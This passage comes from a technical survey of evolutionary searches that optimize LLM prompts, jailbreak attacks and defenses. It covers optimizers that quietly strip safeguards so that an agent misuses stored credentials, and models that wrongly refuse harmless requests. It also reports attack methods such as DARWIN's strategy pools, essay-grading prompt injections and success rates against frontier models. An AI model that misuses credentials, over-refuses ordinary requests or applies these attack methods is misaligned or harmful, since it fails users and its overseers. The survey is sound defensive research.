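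All three final prompts kept the original credential rules word for word, and none caused harm with DeepSeek. In two of them, however, GEPA had rewritten the note template, which nobody had labeled as a safeguard, to include an instruction to log in with the stored credentials. DeepSeek followed the credential rules anyway, but the weaker model Qwen3-30B misused credentials in 2 of 40 runs with one prompt and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with 0 of 80 with the starting text. These seven failures occurred on only four tasks, so they show that the problem can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does. The judge had found every safeguard intact in both prompts, so an operator who relied on it to veto edits would have let the harmful change through and blocked mostly improvements.

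The operator would have gained little in return. Scores on GEPA's validation tasks rose by up to 22 percentage points, but on new tasks the success rate was 35% to 45% with the final prompts, compared with 40% with the starting text.

In a larger set of experiments, So and colleagues proposed deleting one safeguard at a time and used various acceptance rules to decide whether to accept each deletion. The results show why a success-only test can miss the loss of a safeguard. If two safeguards each prevent the same harm, deleting one has almost no visible effect because the other still works, and they call such a deletion masked. In one run, the acceptance rule checked every potentially harmful task in its batch and still approved three deletions in a row. The resulting text led to harm in 2.5% of runs with DeepSeek and 57.5% with Qwen3-30B.

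When the rule accepted any edit that solved more tasks, five of six runs ended up with a harm rate above 5% at some point. None of six did when an edit had to pass a significance test. However, the test protects a safeguard only if deleting it brings no real benefit. The size of a gain relative to the noise is roughly

$$z=\frac{g\sqrt{n}}{\sigma},$$

where $g$ is the average gain in task success, $n$ is the number of test tasks, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference per task. If a safeguard slows the agent down, deleting it gives a positive $g$, and a larger batch makes that gain easier to detect. In a second environment, where the agent cleans up files on a simulated server, they gave one safeguard a cost of 15 points of task success. With 20 tasks per batch, all six runs kept their protection, and with 40 tasks, all six lost it. More testing usually makes an optimizer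 more trustworthy, but here it made the optimizer better at finding safeguards worth deleting.

The simplest remedy is to lock the safety text so that the optimizer can't edit it. In four runs that did this, a language model freely rewrote the rest of the prompt. Success on new tasks rose from 40% to 72.5%, with no harm on DeepSeek and a harm rate of 1.9% on Qwen3-30B. However, one of the final prompts gained a tip, outside the locked text, that discouraged extra account checks. None of these experiments involved an attacker, since the harm came from a trap in the agent's own notes. Ahamed (2026), in *Does DSPy prompt optimization weaken adversarial robustness?*, did test accuracy-only optimizers, including GEPA, against fixed prompt injections, but used only five tasks and found differences within the noise.

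### Three ways to score safety

Once the fitness function includes safety, the search needs a rule for trading it off against everything else. Suppose a search has produced three candidates with these invented scores:

| Candidate | Accuracy | Safety | Tokens per request | Mean of accuracy and safety | Accuracy + safety, minus 0.01 per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.94 | 0.92 | 4,000 | 0.930 | 1.820 |
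| Strict | 0.80 | 0.97 | 500 | 0.885 | 1.765 |
| Short | 0.93 | 0.91 | 500 | 0.920 | 1.835 |

A rule that averages accuracy and safety selects Long. If safety must be at least 0.95, only Strict qualifies. A small penalty for tokens makes Short the winner. A Pareto front over accuracy, safety and token count keeps every candidate, since none dominates another.

*Survival of the Safest* (Sinha, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method, SoS, that alternates between objectives. A language model repeatedly revises a prompt based on its failures on one objective until the best score stops improving. The search then does the same for the other objective, and finally crosses the surviving prompts. After each step it keeps only "locally optimal" prompts, those that score best on one objective among prompts with similar scores on the others. With a tolerance of 0.03, this rule would keep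 Strict from the table above but drop Short, because Long has nearly the same scores as Short and is slightly better on both objectives. SoS ranks the final prompts by a weighted average of their scores, with equal weights by default.

They measured security with 150 prompts from SaladBench, a collection of harmful requests, and a judge model. The table compares SoS at equal weights with two evolutionary searches that scored only accuracy (accuracy / security, in percent):

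| Method | Sentiment | Orthography | Animal taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhaseEvo | 94 / 63 | 72 / 41 | 96 / 48 |
| Promptbreeder | 93 / 100 | 71 / 63 | 100 / 96 |
| SoS | 93 / 100 | 61 / 93 | 99 / 99 |

Promptbreeder did about as well as SoS on two of the three tasks, even though it did not score prompts for security. SoS made a large difference only on orthography, where it scored 30 points higher than Promptbreeder on security and 10 points lower on accuracy. That result depends heavily on the weights, since the same search also found a prompt with 71% accuracy and 44% security, which a different weighting would select.

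One evolved prompt for classifying sentiment includes the rule "Only accept inputs that are related to positive and constructive topics." Taken literally, that excludes angry reviews, which a sentiment classifier has to handle. The accuracy score didn't reveal a problem, presumably because the model didn't apply the rule literally or the test sentences were mild. Sinha and colleagues tested only against fixed prompts, not adaptive attacks.

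In *SAPO*, Boateng, Johnson and colleagues (2026) replaced the weighted average with a constraint, maximizing accuracy subject to a minimum level of security. This reverses the defender's problem from the section on formal arguments, which set the minimum on usefulness instead of safety. One agent writes candidate prompts, a second tests their security, a third measures accuracy, and a fourth combines the feedback and adjusts the weights for the next round. A strict minimum would rule out trading safety for accuracy, but Boateng and colleagues write that candidates above the threshold are "favored for selection", so the minimum may not be absolute.

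On six tasks from the two benchmark families that Sinha and colleagues used, SAPO had perfect security scores on HarmBench, and its combined accuracy was at least 2.6% higher than that of the single-objective baselines. Since SAPO was both safer and more accurate than searches that optimized only for accuracy, it probably benefits from better feedback as well as from the constraint. The abstract mentions no adaptive attack.

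Mukherjee and Tanjim (2026), in *MoMHa*, added length as a third objective. Their search evolves more than a prompt: a coding agent, Claude Code, rewrites the Python program around a model, including its prompts, retries and checks. The agent can read the code, scores and transcripts of earlier candidates. Although Mukherjee and Tanjim describe the goal as a Pareto front over accuracy, safety and tokens, the search itself ranks candidates by a single number,

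$$R=\text{accuracy}+\text{safety}-\lambda\,\text{tokens},$$

with $\lambda$ set so that saving 1,000 tokens is worth one point of accuracy. This is the rule in the last column of the table of invented candidates. Pareto methods come in only when they compare the finished systems.

The safety experiment used requests that are harmful only for particular users, such as an order for tequila from someone with hepatitis. Half of the score came from refusing these requests and half from helping an ordinary user with the same kind of request, so a program that refused everything could earn only half the score. The evolved program first classified the user's profile and then decided whether the request was dangerous for that person.

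| System | Safety score | Mean accuracy on seven skills |
|---|---|---|
| MH (same kind of search, accuracy only) | 0.569 | 0.478 |
| GEPA | 0.669 | – |
| TextGrad | 0.747 | – |
| DSPy | – | 0.542 |
| MoMHa | 0.781 | 0.539 |

DSPy was marginally more accurate but used 2,229 tokens per example, compared with 672 for MoMHa. MoMHa's safety lead over MH is large, but some of it came from written guidance. When Mukherjee and Tanjim removed the safety notes they had given the coding agent, the score fell to 0.716, about a third of the way back to MH. Their headline "joint score" is harder to interpret because it multiplies accuracy on every task, even programming, by the same safety score. A safer system therefore also appears to be better at programming.

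They also tried optimizing accuracy and safety first and token use second. Optimizing all three at once gave a higher average score (0.611 compared with 0.584) and used 95 fewer tokens per example. The staged search did worse because its first stage fixed the program's structure before the second stage began reducing token use. Sinha and colleagues had found that working on one objective until it stopped improving beat two other schedules, but neither of those schedules improved both objectives in the same revision. The safety tests for MoMHa used fixed requests, and nobody tried to disguise a dangerous one.

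### A defense that keeps revising itself

In all of these methods, the search ends before deployment and the operator installs its result. *EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) instead makes revisions during deployment.

1. A small classifier labels each request as safe or unsafe. Safe requests go straight to the target model.
2. For an unsafe request, a guard model writes a defensive prompt that summarizes the task, lists its risky elements, and says how to respond. The target model sees this text in place of the original request.
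3. A third model scores the response for safety from 1 to 10.
4. If the score is too low, the guard reads the failed attempts and writes a new defensive prompt. This repeats until a response passes or the system reaches its limit.

This method most closely resembles mutation with a single survivor. It has no population or crossover, so it isn't an evolutionary prompt search in the usual sense. Before deployment, Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the guard on pairs of better and worse defensive prompts, so the improvement comes partly from changed weights, whereas the search in Defensive Prompt Patch changes only the text.

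Li and colleagues ran both static and adaptive tests with AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that develops its own jailbreak strategies and learns from the target's responses. In the adaptive tests, it ran against the defended model for up to 20 iterations per request. The ASRs, in percent:

| Target | No defense, static | EvoDefense, static | No defense, adaptive | EvoDefense, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
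| Qwen 7B | 39.7 | 4.4 | 30.5 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.4 | 6.2 | 40.3 | 7.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 40.0 | 4.4 | 38.4 | 5.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.9 | 8.8 | 45.3 | 11.3 |

The adaptive attack gained only one to three points over the static one. It also took about twice as many iterations on average, 15 to 17 compared with 6 to 9 on the undefended models. This is the best adaptive result for any defense in this section, though it comes from a single attack with a modest budget. The guard's training data also included AutoDAN-Turbo attacks, though on other requests and only against Qwen. A different attack, or one aimed mainly at the classifier in step 1, might do considerably better.

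A second round of revision usually helped. On Qwen, for instance, it cut the PAIR attack's ASR from 8.1% to 2.8%. Further rounds made little consistent difference, and sometimes the ASR rose slightly.

Win rates on AlpacaEval fell by about one to three points on seven models, so the loss in usefulness looks small. But AlpacaEval consists of ordinary requests, which the classifier mostly passes along unchanged, and Li and colleagues trained the classifier partly on other requests from the same collection. Harmless requests that look dangerous would be a harder test.

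### Evolving a rule for altering prompts

Another option is to evolve a rule that changes the user's text before the model reads it. *A Novel Defense Method against Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kaška, 2026), a master's thesis at Brno University of Technology, does this with genetic programming, which evolves small programs. Each program inserts special characters at certain points in a prompt, on the theory that jailbreaks depend on exact wording more than ordinary requests do. The fitness function rewards less harmful responses and shorter insertions.

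In *Evolving Robust Defenses*, a paper on the same project for a student conference, Kaška reports tests on 33 open-weight models with 22 jailbreak attacks. A judge scored each response from 0 (refusal) to 10 (full compliance with the harmful request). The results:

| | No defense | Evolved rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mean harmful-compliance score | 6.65 | 4.49 |
| Responses scored 8 to 10 | 49.8% | 26.9% |
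| Responses scored 0 to 2 | 6.1% | 50.1% |

With the rule in place, the models still responded normally to 87.8% of harmless requests, within 1.1 points of the undefended models. That is a good result given that the fitness score never measured usefulness directly, although the length penalty probably helped. On Kaška's combined measure of harm prevented and usefulness kept, the rule beat three existing defenses in 73.4% of model-attack pairings.

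More than a quarter of the responses to attacks still complied almost fully, so an attacker with a few different jailbreaks would often get through. Kaška states that the evaluation did not include adaptive attacks. They would be an important test for this defense because the rule always makes the same changes to the same prompt, so an attacker who obtains it can apply it to each candidate jailbreak and keep the ones that still work. SmoothLLM changes prompts at random, so an attacker can't know in advance exactly what the model will read.

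### Over-refusal

The most common failure of a defense search is over-refusal. Including harmless requests in the fitness function helps only if some of them resemble harmful ones. An instruction that makes a model reject any mention of poison would do well on a test set of recipes and holiday plans, but the model would then refuse a parent who asks which houseplants are toxic.

*EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses an evolutionary search to find harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. Attack searches work similarly but look for harmful requests that models answer. The *EVOREFUSE* search starts from one request, and GPT-4o writes variants that add misleading context, alarming words or strong emotion, each with an explanation of why it is harmless. A separate GPT-4o check discards any variants that seem unsafe. The search then scores the rest, combines parts of the best ones,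 and checks the results again.

The fitness of a request $x$ is

$$F(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\log p(\text{refusal}\mid y_k)+\frac{\lambda}{T_k}\log p(y_k\mid x)\right],$$

where $y_1,\dots,y_K$ are sampled responses and $T_k$ is the length of response $y_k$. The first term is high if a classifier reads the response as a refusal. The second is high if the target model, Llama 3.1 8B, was confident in what it wrote, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. To avoid getting stuck, the search sometimes moves to a request with a lower score, and does so less often as it goes on.

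This produced a test set of 582 requests. On average, nine models refused 35% of them, compared with 19% for the next-hardest collection. Llama 3.1 8B refused 65%, but the search had optimized against that model. Without it, the averages are 31% and 20%. Claude 3.5 refused 74%, the most of any model, and Mistral 7B refused 12%. Human annotators considered 93% of the requests safe, 5% debatable and 2% unsafe, so nearly all of these refusals were mistakes.

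Many refusals of harmless requests seem to come from individual words. Llama refused a request for a "dangerous" cake recipe that could "explode" with flavor, but answered when Wu and colleagues changed the words to "bold" and "burst". They also measured how much each word contributed to the refusals and found terms such as "exploit" and "fraud" among the highest, even in harmless contexts.

They also used the method to make 3,000 training examples and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with and without them. The table gives refusal rates in percent. The first two columns are for harmful requests, where higher rates are better, and the other three are for harmless requests, where lower rates are better.

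| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | JailbreakV | XSTest | SGTest | EvoRefuse test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94 | 53 | 11 | 14 | 65 |
| Fine-tuned on safety data only | 100 | 81 | 47 | 45 | 93 |
| With evolved harmless requests added | 96 | 74 | 6 | 8 | 32 |
| Same data, trained on preferred and rejected answers | 89 | 66 | 2 | 1 | 30 |

Fine-tuning on safety data alone made the model refuse far more jailbreaks, but it also roughly quadrupled wrongful refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts written by hand. Adding the evolved requests brought wrongful refusals below their original level and kept most of the gain on JailbreakV. The last version refused the fewest harmless requests, but also refused fewer HarmBench requests than the original model. All the harmful requests came from existing benchmarks, so the experiments did not test the fine-tuned models against adaptive attacks.

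When Wu and colleagues added a system prompt that told models to refuse unsafe requests, the models wrongly refused more often. The advantage of the evolved training data over the best alternative also shrank, from about 30% fewer wrongful refusals to about 14% fewer in the ordinary fine-tuned version. Wu and colleagues used their method to change weights and didn't evolve an instruction. Anyone who does evolve one could add the 582 requests to the part of the fitness function that scores responses to harmless requests, to penalize wrongful refusals.

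### Honesty and evolved constitutions

Jailbreak resistance is a narrow part of alignment. People also want models to be honest, cooperate, and keep to their principles under pressure, and a fitness function could reward any of these if someone found a way to measure it. Few researchers have published attempts at this. The two closest examples evolve constitutions, which are written sets of principles that govern a model's behavior. Both come from the same research group.

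Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, put six language-model agents in a small grid-world. The agents gather resources for two team projects and can also talk, steal or attack. Every ten turns, the simulation eliminates the agent that has contributed least, so harming a rival can pay off. The fitness function is

$$S=0.5P+0.3V-0.2C,$$

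where $P$ is progress on the projects, $V$ is the share of agents that survive, and $C$ is the rate of aggressive actions. Scores below zero count as zero. Three populations of ten constitutions evolved for 30 iterations and exchanged their best members every five.

| Constitution | Stability score | Productivity | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoard | 0.000 | 26% | 100% |
| "Helpful, harmless, honest" | 0.249 | 30% | 0% |
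| Written by Claude Opus 4.5, which knew the objective | 0.332 | 51% | 9% |
| Evolved | 0.556 | 91% | 0% |

At most two of the six agents can survive, so the highest possible score is 0.6, and the evolved constitution came close to it. Its top-priority rule required agents carrying resources to deposit them before moving on or sending messages.

The result is much weaker evidence about alignment than the scores suggest. The helpful, harmless and honest constitution also led to no conflict, and just as many agents survived under it. The whole difference in scores came from productivity, so the search had mainly found better advice for playing this game. The fitness function also doesn't score honesty, and agents under the evolved constitution had few chances to lie, because social actions such as messages made up 0.9% of what they did, compared with 62.2% under the helpful, harmless and honest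 one. The tests included no attacker, and the only pressure to misbehave was the temptation to sabotage other agents.

A follow-up, *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), pitted the evolved constitution against a hostile one that evolved against it for 30 generations. Three agents followed each constitution in a modified version of the grid-world. This counts as an adaptive attack, but on a team's performance in a game rather than on a model's refusals.

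Their first attempt failed because the hostile side's fitness was its own score, which didn't depend on how the other side did. It evolved into a productive team that mostly left its opponents alone. If they had stopped there, the original constitution would have looked robust against an opponent that had no reason to attack. They then changed the fitness to the hostile team's score minus its opponent's. The hostile side still trailed throughout, by 0.27 on average and by 0.08 at its closest.

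Kumar and colleagues don't claim that the constitution is robust in general. They scored each hostile constitution on only two simulated games, which may have been too few to find strong attackers. In a separate experiment that rewarded the hostile side only for hurting its opponent, the search got worse over time with two games per candidate, but five games were enough to sustain a strong attacker.

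They also changed the game so that an attack rarely worked unless several attackers acted together. The constitution's average lead grew from 0.27 to 0.66, with no change to its text.

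## Experiments that evolve attacks and defenses together

Kumar and colleagues evolved a hostile constitution against an opponent that stayed the same for all 30 generations. Co-evolution changes both sides, in the hope that a defense evolved against a long series of improving attacks will work better against the next one.

### The two-population loop

One round of co-evolution has four steps.

1. Score each attack against the current defenses. Its fitness is its average ASR.
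2. Keep the best attacks and breed new ones from them.
3. Score each defense against the attacks and on harmless requests, then keep the best defenses and vary them. If the defense is a trained model, train it on the attacks that succeeded.
4. Start again with the new attacks and defenses.

Dong and colleagues give an update rule for the two populations. In simpler notation, it is

$$A_{t+1}=f(A_t \mid D_t),\qquad D_{t+1}=g(D_t \mid A_t),$$

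where $A_t$ and $D_t$ are the attack and defense populations at round $t$, and $f$ and $g$ stand for the usual selection and variation on each side. The difference from an ordinary search is the term after the bar, which makes each side's fitness depend on the other's current members. An attack that scored 0.8 in one round can score 0.1 in the next without a word of it changing. The formula updates both sides at once, but most published systems take turns, with the attacker first, so the defender trains against $A_{t+1}$.

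Suppose each population has 20 members and the test uses 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. A round then takes 20 × 20 × 100 + 20 × 100 = 42,000 queries, and ten rounds take 420,000. That is about a tenth of the queries needed to re-evolve the attacks for each of 200 candidate defenses, as in the earlier budget. The drawback is that a defense only has to beat the attacks that are in the population when the search scores it.

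### Cycling, forgetting and disengagement

Suppose four defenses and three attacks have these invented harm rates:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Defense 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Defense 3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Defense 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Each side responds only to the other's latest move. The operator starts with defense 1. The attacker finds attack 2, so the operator switches to defense 2. The attacker moves to attack 3, and the operator to defense 3. The attacker then moves to attack 1, and the operator returns to defense 1. Each of the operator's switches cut the harm rate from 0.9 to 0.1, so a graph of the search would show steady success, yet the operator has gained nothing. Defense 4 has by far the lowest worst-case harm rate, but the search never picks it because, against any single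 attack, another defense gets the rate down to 0.1, compared with 0.4 for defense 4.

Researchers in evolutionary computation call this cycling. According to *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021), it is more likely in intransitive contests, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) describes two further failures. Forgetting means losing the ability to beat an old opponent, as when switching from defense 1 to defense 2 raises attack 1's harm from 0.1 to 0.5. Disengagement occurs when one side is so much stronger that the other has nothing to learn from. If the current defense stops every attack, all the attacks score zero, and selection can't distinguish those that nearly worked from nonsense.

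These failures are common. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) notes that earlier experiments had shown no evidence of long-term overall progress and that cycling also occurs in nature, among side-blotched lizards.

The standard remedy is an archive of past opponents. The oldest version, the Hall of Fame from 1997, stores the best member of each generation, and new candidates must also compete against these stored members. In the example, suppose the operator picks the defense with the lowest average harm over every attack seen so far. After attacks 2 and 3, the operator picks defense 3, which averages 0.3. After all three attacks, defenses 1 to 3 average 0.5 each, so the operator picks defense 4, which averages 0.4. Picking the defense with the lowest worst-case harm would select defense 4 one round earlier. Each round takes more computation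 as the archive grows, so later versions prune it, for example by storing only unique members that no other member dominates.

### Text on both sides

*AEGIS* (Liu, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) evolves both attacks and defenses as prompts. A language model grades student essays, and a dishonest student can plant text in an essay to raise the grade (a prompt injection). The search alternates for eight cycles between evolving these injections and evolving instructions for detecting them. In each turn, GPT-4.1-mini revises the current candidates based on their failures, and the best candidates stay in a small pool. An attack's fitness is the average of how often it escapes detection and how much it raises the grade. A detection prompt's fitness is the average of the share of attacks it catches and the share of honest essays it passes.

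Liu and colleagues tested the detection prompts on 143 essays in which real students had planted injections and 100 honest essays, none of them used in the search. The share of injections caught rose from 8% to 84%, while a handwritten prompt caught 64%. The share of honest essays wrongly flagged also rose, from 1% to about 12%, while the handwritten prompt flagged 9%. The final prompt told the model to report an injection whenever the intent was ambiguous, which probably contributed to both increases. After two cycles, the detection rate had already reached 75%. The final prompt caught 98% of injections when run on Gemini 2.5 Flash but 15% on GPT-4.1-nano.

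*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the model weights fixed. Its guardrail approves or rejects each action that an AI agent proposes, and explains its rejections. These explanations can help the agent finish the user's legitimate task, but an attacker can also use them to plan the next attempt. Both the attacker and the guardrail evolve libraries of written rules. Each training case pairs a harmful goal with a harmless one in the same setting, so a guardrail that rejected everything would score badly.

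With the strongest guardrail model, the average attack success rate (ASR) across three agents fell from 78.4% with no guardrail to 14.1%. However, the ablations suggest that co-evolution accounts for only a small part of this drop. With a smaller guardrail model and one agent, the ASR was 95.0% with no guardrail, 39.3% with the handwritten base instructions alone, and 31.1% after co-evolution. Combining the base instructions with a fixed refusal message, without any evolution, gave an ASR of 30.3%. But the agent finished more legitimate tasks under attack with the evolved rules (68.4%) than with the fixed message (58.6%).

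### Text against a trained model

More often, the attack is a text or a strategy, while the defense is a model whose weights change. Further training can make the model forget what it learned about old attacks, whereas an old attack stays in a pool of texts unless the search deletes it.

*Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this design, called CEMMA, to models that read both images and text. The attacker evolves the text and leaves the image fixed. Besides mutation and crossover, it uses differential evolution, which compares a successful prompt with a failed one and applies the difference to a third. Every successful attack goes into an archive. After each generation, CEMMA fine-tunes the defender on safe responses to the archived attacks, mixed with a much larger number of harmless conversations.

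Against a fixed model, Qwen-VL-Plus, the attack search raised the ASR on SafeBench from 38.6% to a peak between 62.7% and 78.6%, depending on which language model wrote the offspring. Offspring of a successful prompt usually keep its image and harmful request, so easy requests could have become more common in the population and raised the ASR even if the wording did not improve.

The full loop ran for three generations with 20 prompts each. On an attack source that the search had not used, the unsafe requests in VLGuard, the defended models had these ASRs:

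| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on a fixed attack set | CEMMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.9% | 13.2% | 5.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 66.7% | 39.5% | 34.2% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of 38 or 39 prompts. If so, CEMMA beat ordinary fine-tuning by three prompts on Qwen and two on LLaVA. On two other unfamiliar sources, ASR was between 0% and about 6% with both methods. CEMMA's Qwen model refused none of the harmless requests in the test. The results favor co-evolution, but they are too small to establish how much it adds.

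### DARWIN

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these text-against-model systems. Its attacker keeps a pool of written jailbreak strategies, which grew from 50 to 200. New strategies come from public sources, crossover and mutation, and analysis of failed attacks. Each must work on a small open model before it joins the pool. During an attack, the system combines strategies and learns from the target's responses which to try next.

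The table shows HarmBench results with up to 60 queries per request. For comparison, it includes the attacker from *MAGIC* (2026), a system that trains two language models against each other.

| Target | MAGIC attacker, ASR | DARWIN attacker, ASR | DARWIN, mean harm score (0 to 1) | DARWIN, mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.2% | 99.7% | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.5% | 93.7% | 0.53 | 18.4 |
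| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.5% | 93.0% | 0.55 | 15.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 78.2% | 0.47 | 28.2 |

A second judge gave almost the same attack success rates. The results look less extreme when measured by harm score, which rates how specific and convincing an answer is. Successful answers from GPT-5.5 averaged at most about 0.57, so many of the "complete" jailbreaks apparently gave mediocre help.

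The attack success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.2% to 56.5% without crossover and mutation, and to 52.0% without new strategies from public sources.

The defense is a separate classifier that reads each request before the protected model does. In each of 20 rounds, the attacker disguises both harmful and harmless requests to make the classifier misjudge them, and the classifier then trains on the disguised and original versions. Nine-tenths of the training examples are harmless. This is meant to teach the classifier to judge a request by its content, since a strange format no longer indicates harm.

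The final classifier caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe requests across nine benchmarks, compared with 89.0% for the best competing classifier and 84.7% for the model it started from. It also allowed nearly 100% of harmless requests on six benchmarks, but these consist of ordinary questions in subjects such as science and arithmetic. It allowed fewer harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, 97.6% in XSTest and 80.0% in JBB-Behaviors. The JBB-Behaviors figure fell to 59.0% when Qi and colleagues left the harmless training requests undisguised.

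They also trained versions with the same budget but less co-evolution:

| Training | Unsafe requests caught |
|---|---|
| Fixed attacks from the final attacker | 89.6% |
| New attacks each round, from a fixed pool of 200 strategies | 92.5% |
| Evolving pool, without feedback from the current classifier | 91.7% |
| Full DARWIN | 95.0% |

Co-evolution therefore added 5.4 points over static training, but more than half of that came from generating new attacks against the current classifier. Letting the strategies evolve as well added 2.5 points.

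### Archives in practice

DARWIN's strategy pool archives attack methods, while CEMMA archives successful prompts. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) gives its defender a memory bank, which can take in new attacks without further training. AEGIS keeps a pool of each side's best prompts but trains each side only against the other's current best, so the pool doesn't protect against forgetting in the same way.

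FORK stores every past version of both sides. It chooses each round's opponents by solving a game much like the two-by-two example of attacks and instructions, and this favors versions that expose current weaknesses. When Man and colleagues instead always trained against the latest opponent, the ASR rose from 31.1% to 36.2%. This is direct evidence that an archive helps, though each setup had only one training run.

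Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, measured forgetting directly. Take the attacks $x$ that worked at an earlier step $t_0$, and replay them at a later step $t$. The forgetting score is

$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)-\mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big],$$

which is positive if the defender has become more vulnerable to its old opponents. Their system trains both attacker and defender by reinforcement learning, so it isn't an evolutionary prompt search, but it has the same problems. It stores successful attacks and replays those that still seem dangerous. An attack with $s$ successes and $f$ failures has an estimated threat of $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$. A new attack with one success starts at 2/3 and drops to 1/2 after one refusal. The counts also shrink every round, so old evidence matters less as the defender changes. An attack leaves the archive only after several trials and a low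 estimate, because a single refusal may be luck. In tests between saved versions, no earlier attacker succeeded against a later defender more than 1.88% of the time.

DACE also rewards its attacker for variety, using a grid of 120 combinations of risk category and attack style, partly taken from Rainbow Teaming. Without this reward, an attacker can get worse as it trains. Yu and colleagues found that MAGIC's attacker had an average success rate of 43.9% halfway through training on four models not used in training, but only 14.3% at the end, below the 33.5% of an untrained model. DACE's attacker reached 67.7%.

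The attacker's collapse makes the defender seem safer than it is. MAGIC's defender failed 3.8% of the time against the final attacker it trained with, 10.5% against the untrained model, and 16.3% against DACE's attacker, about four times the first rate.

*CHASE* (2026) reports a different distortion. Over three cycles, its attacker's attack success rate (ASR) rose from 51% to 76%, but the responses it obtained became less convincing, with scores dropping from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. The defender kept improving against five held-out attacks, but by less each time.

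### Attacks from outside the loop

To support a claim that a defense remains robust, researchers need to search for attacks on the finished defense with a method that was not used to train it. Several of these systems have not been tested this way.

| System | Test of the finished defense by outside attacks |
|---|---|
| AEGIS | fixed set of student injections |
| CEMMA | fixed benchmarks |
| DARWIN | fixed benchmarks, and a fixed set of unfamiliar attack types |
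| FORK | adaptive attacker run by a different model |
| DACE | several published attack searches |

The fixed sets still provide some evidence about generalization. Qi and colleagues kept some attack families out of the whole DARWIN process for a test set. The ASR on this set fell from 54% against an early classifier to 26% against the final one, while training against a fixed pool of 50 strategies left it at 49%. The final classifier therefore generalized somewhat to unseen attacks, but about a quarter still succeeded even though nobody had adapted those prompts to it.

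In FORK's main test, the attacker adapted to every message from the guardrail and had five attempts. GLM-5 wrote the attacks, while Claude Sonnet 5 was the attacker in training. Man and colleagues acknowledge that attacks optimized at length against the frozen guardrail might expose other failures.

DACE faced the broadest set of outside searches. The ASRs on HarmBench, in percent, with GPT-4o as judge:

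| Attack | Qwen 2.5 7B | with MAGIC | with DACE | Llama 3.1 8B | with MAGIC | with DACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.9 | 11.3 | 10.3 | 20.6 | 13.4 | 2.2 |
| PAIR | 44.4 | 25.3 | 17.8 | 37.2 | 20.9 | 7.2 |
| TAP | 63.8 | 35.6 | 33.4 | 45.9 | 24.7 | 10.0 |
| AutoDAN | 47.8 | 24.4 | 22.2 | 34.7 | 20.3 | 7.2 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0 | 54.7 | 42.8 | 59.7 | 26.6 | 22.8 |

Neither defender had trained against these searches, but both resisted all of them better than the original models did. AutoDAN-Turbo remained the most effective search.

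The protection was much weaker against attacks that spread a request over several messages. DACE's attacker had only rewritten single messages. When Yu and colleagues ran X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack with ten strategies per request, it succeeded on 94.9% of requests with the original Qwen model, 85.4% with MAGIC and 79.1% with DACE.

Qi and colleagues also ran DARWIN's attacker against the finished defenders of two other co-evolution systems, again with at most 60 queries per request. It succeeded on 97% to 100% of requests against three MAGIC defenders and on 92% against one from Lifelong Safety Alignment. Against the MAGIC defender built on Qwen 2.5 7B, AutoDAN-Turbo had succeeded on 54.7% of requests, while DARWIN's attacker succeeded on every request, after an average of 2.8 queries. The only adaptive search that Qi and colleagues ran against DARWIN's own classifier was the one that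 had trained it, so that classifier has not had a comparable test.

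## Re-tests of published defenses and what a robustness score must report

Qi and colleagues ran their attacker against other groups' finished defenders, and it succeeded on more than 90% of requests against each one. Nasr and colleagues had carried out a broader re-test in October 2025, attacking 12 defenses, most of which had an attack success rate near zero in their designers' own tests.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

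The 12 defenses work in four ways:

- Prompting. Spotlighting marks trusted text with special delimiters, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material, and RPO adds an optimized defensive prompt.
- Training. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign fine-tune a model on examples of attacks.
- Filtering. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that screen text for attacks.
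- Secret checks. Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

Nasr and colleagues attacked the defenses with gradient-based search, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search, and human attackers. In the evolutionary search, a language model wrote the mutations after reading earlier attempts and the target's responses, and a MAP-Elites grid stored the best prompts. A critic model graded each attempt from 1 to 10, because a yes-or-no grade would have given the search almost no guidance. For each defense, the researchers chose the attacks they expected to work best, and they checked the successful ones by hand.

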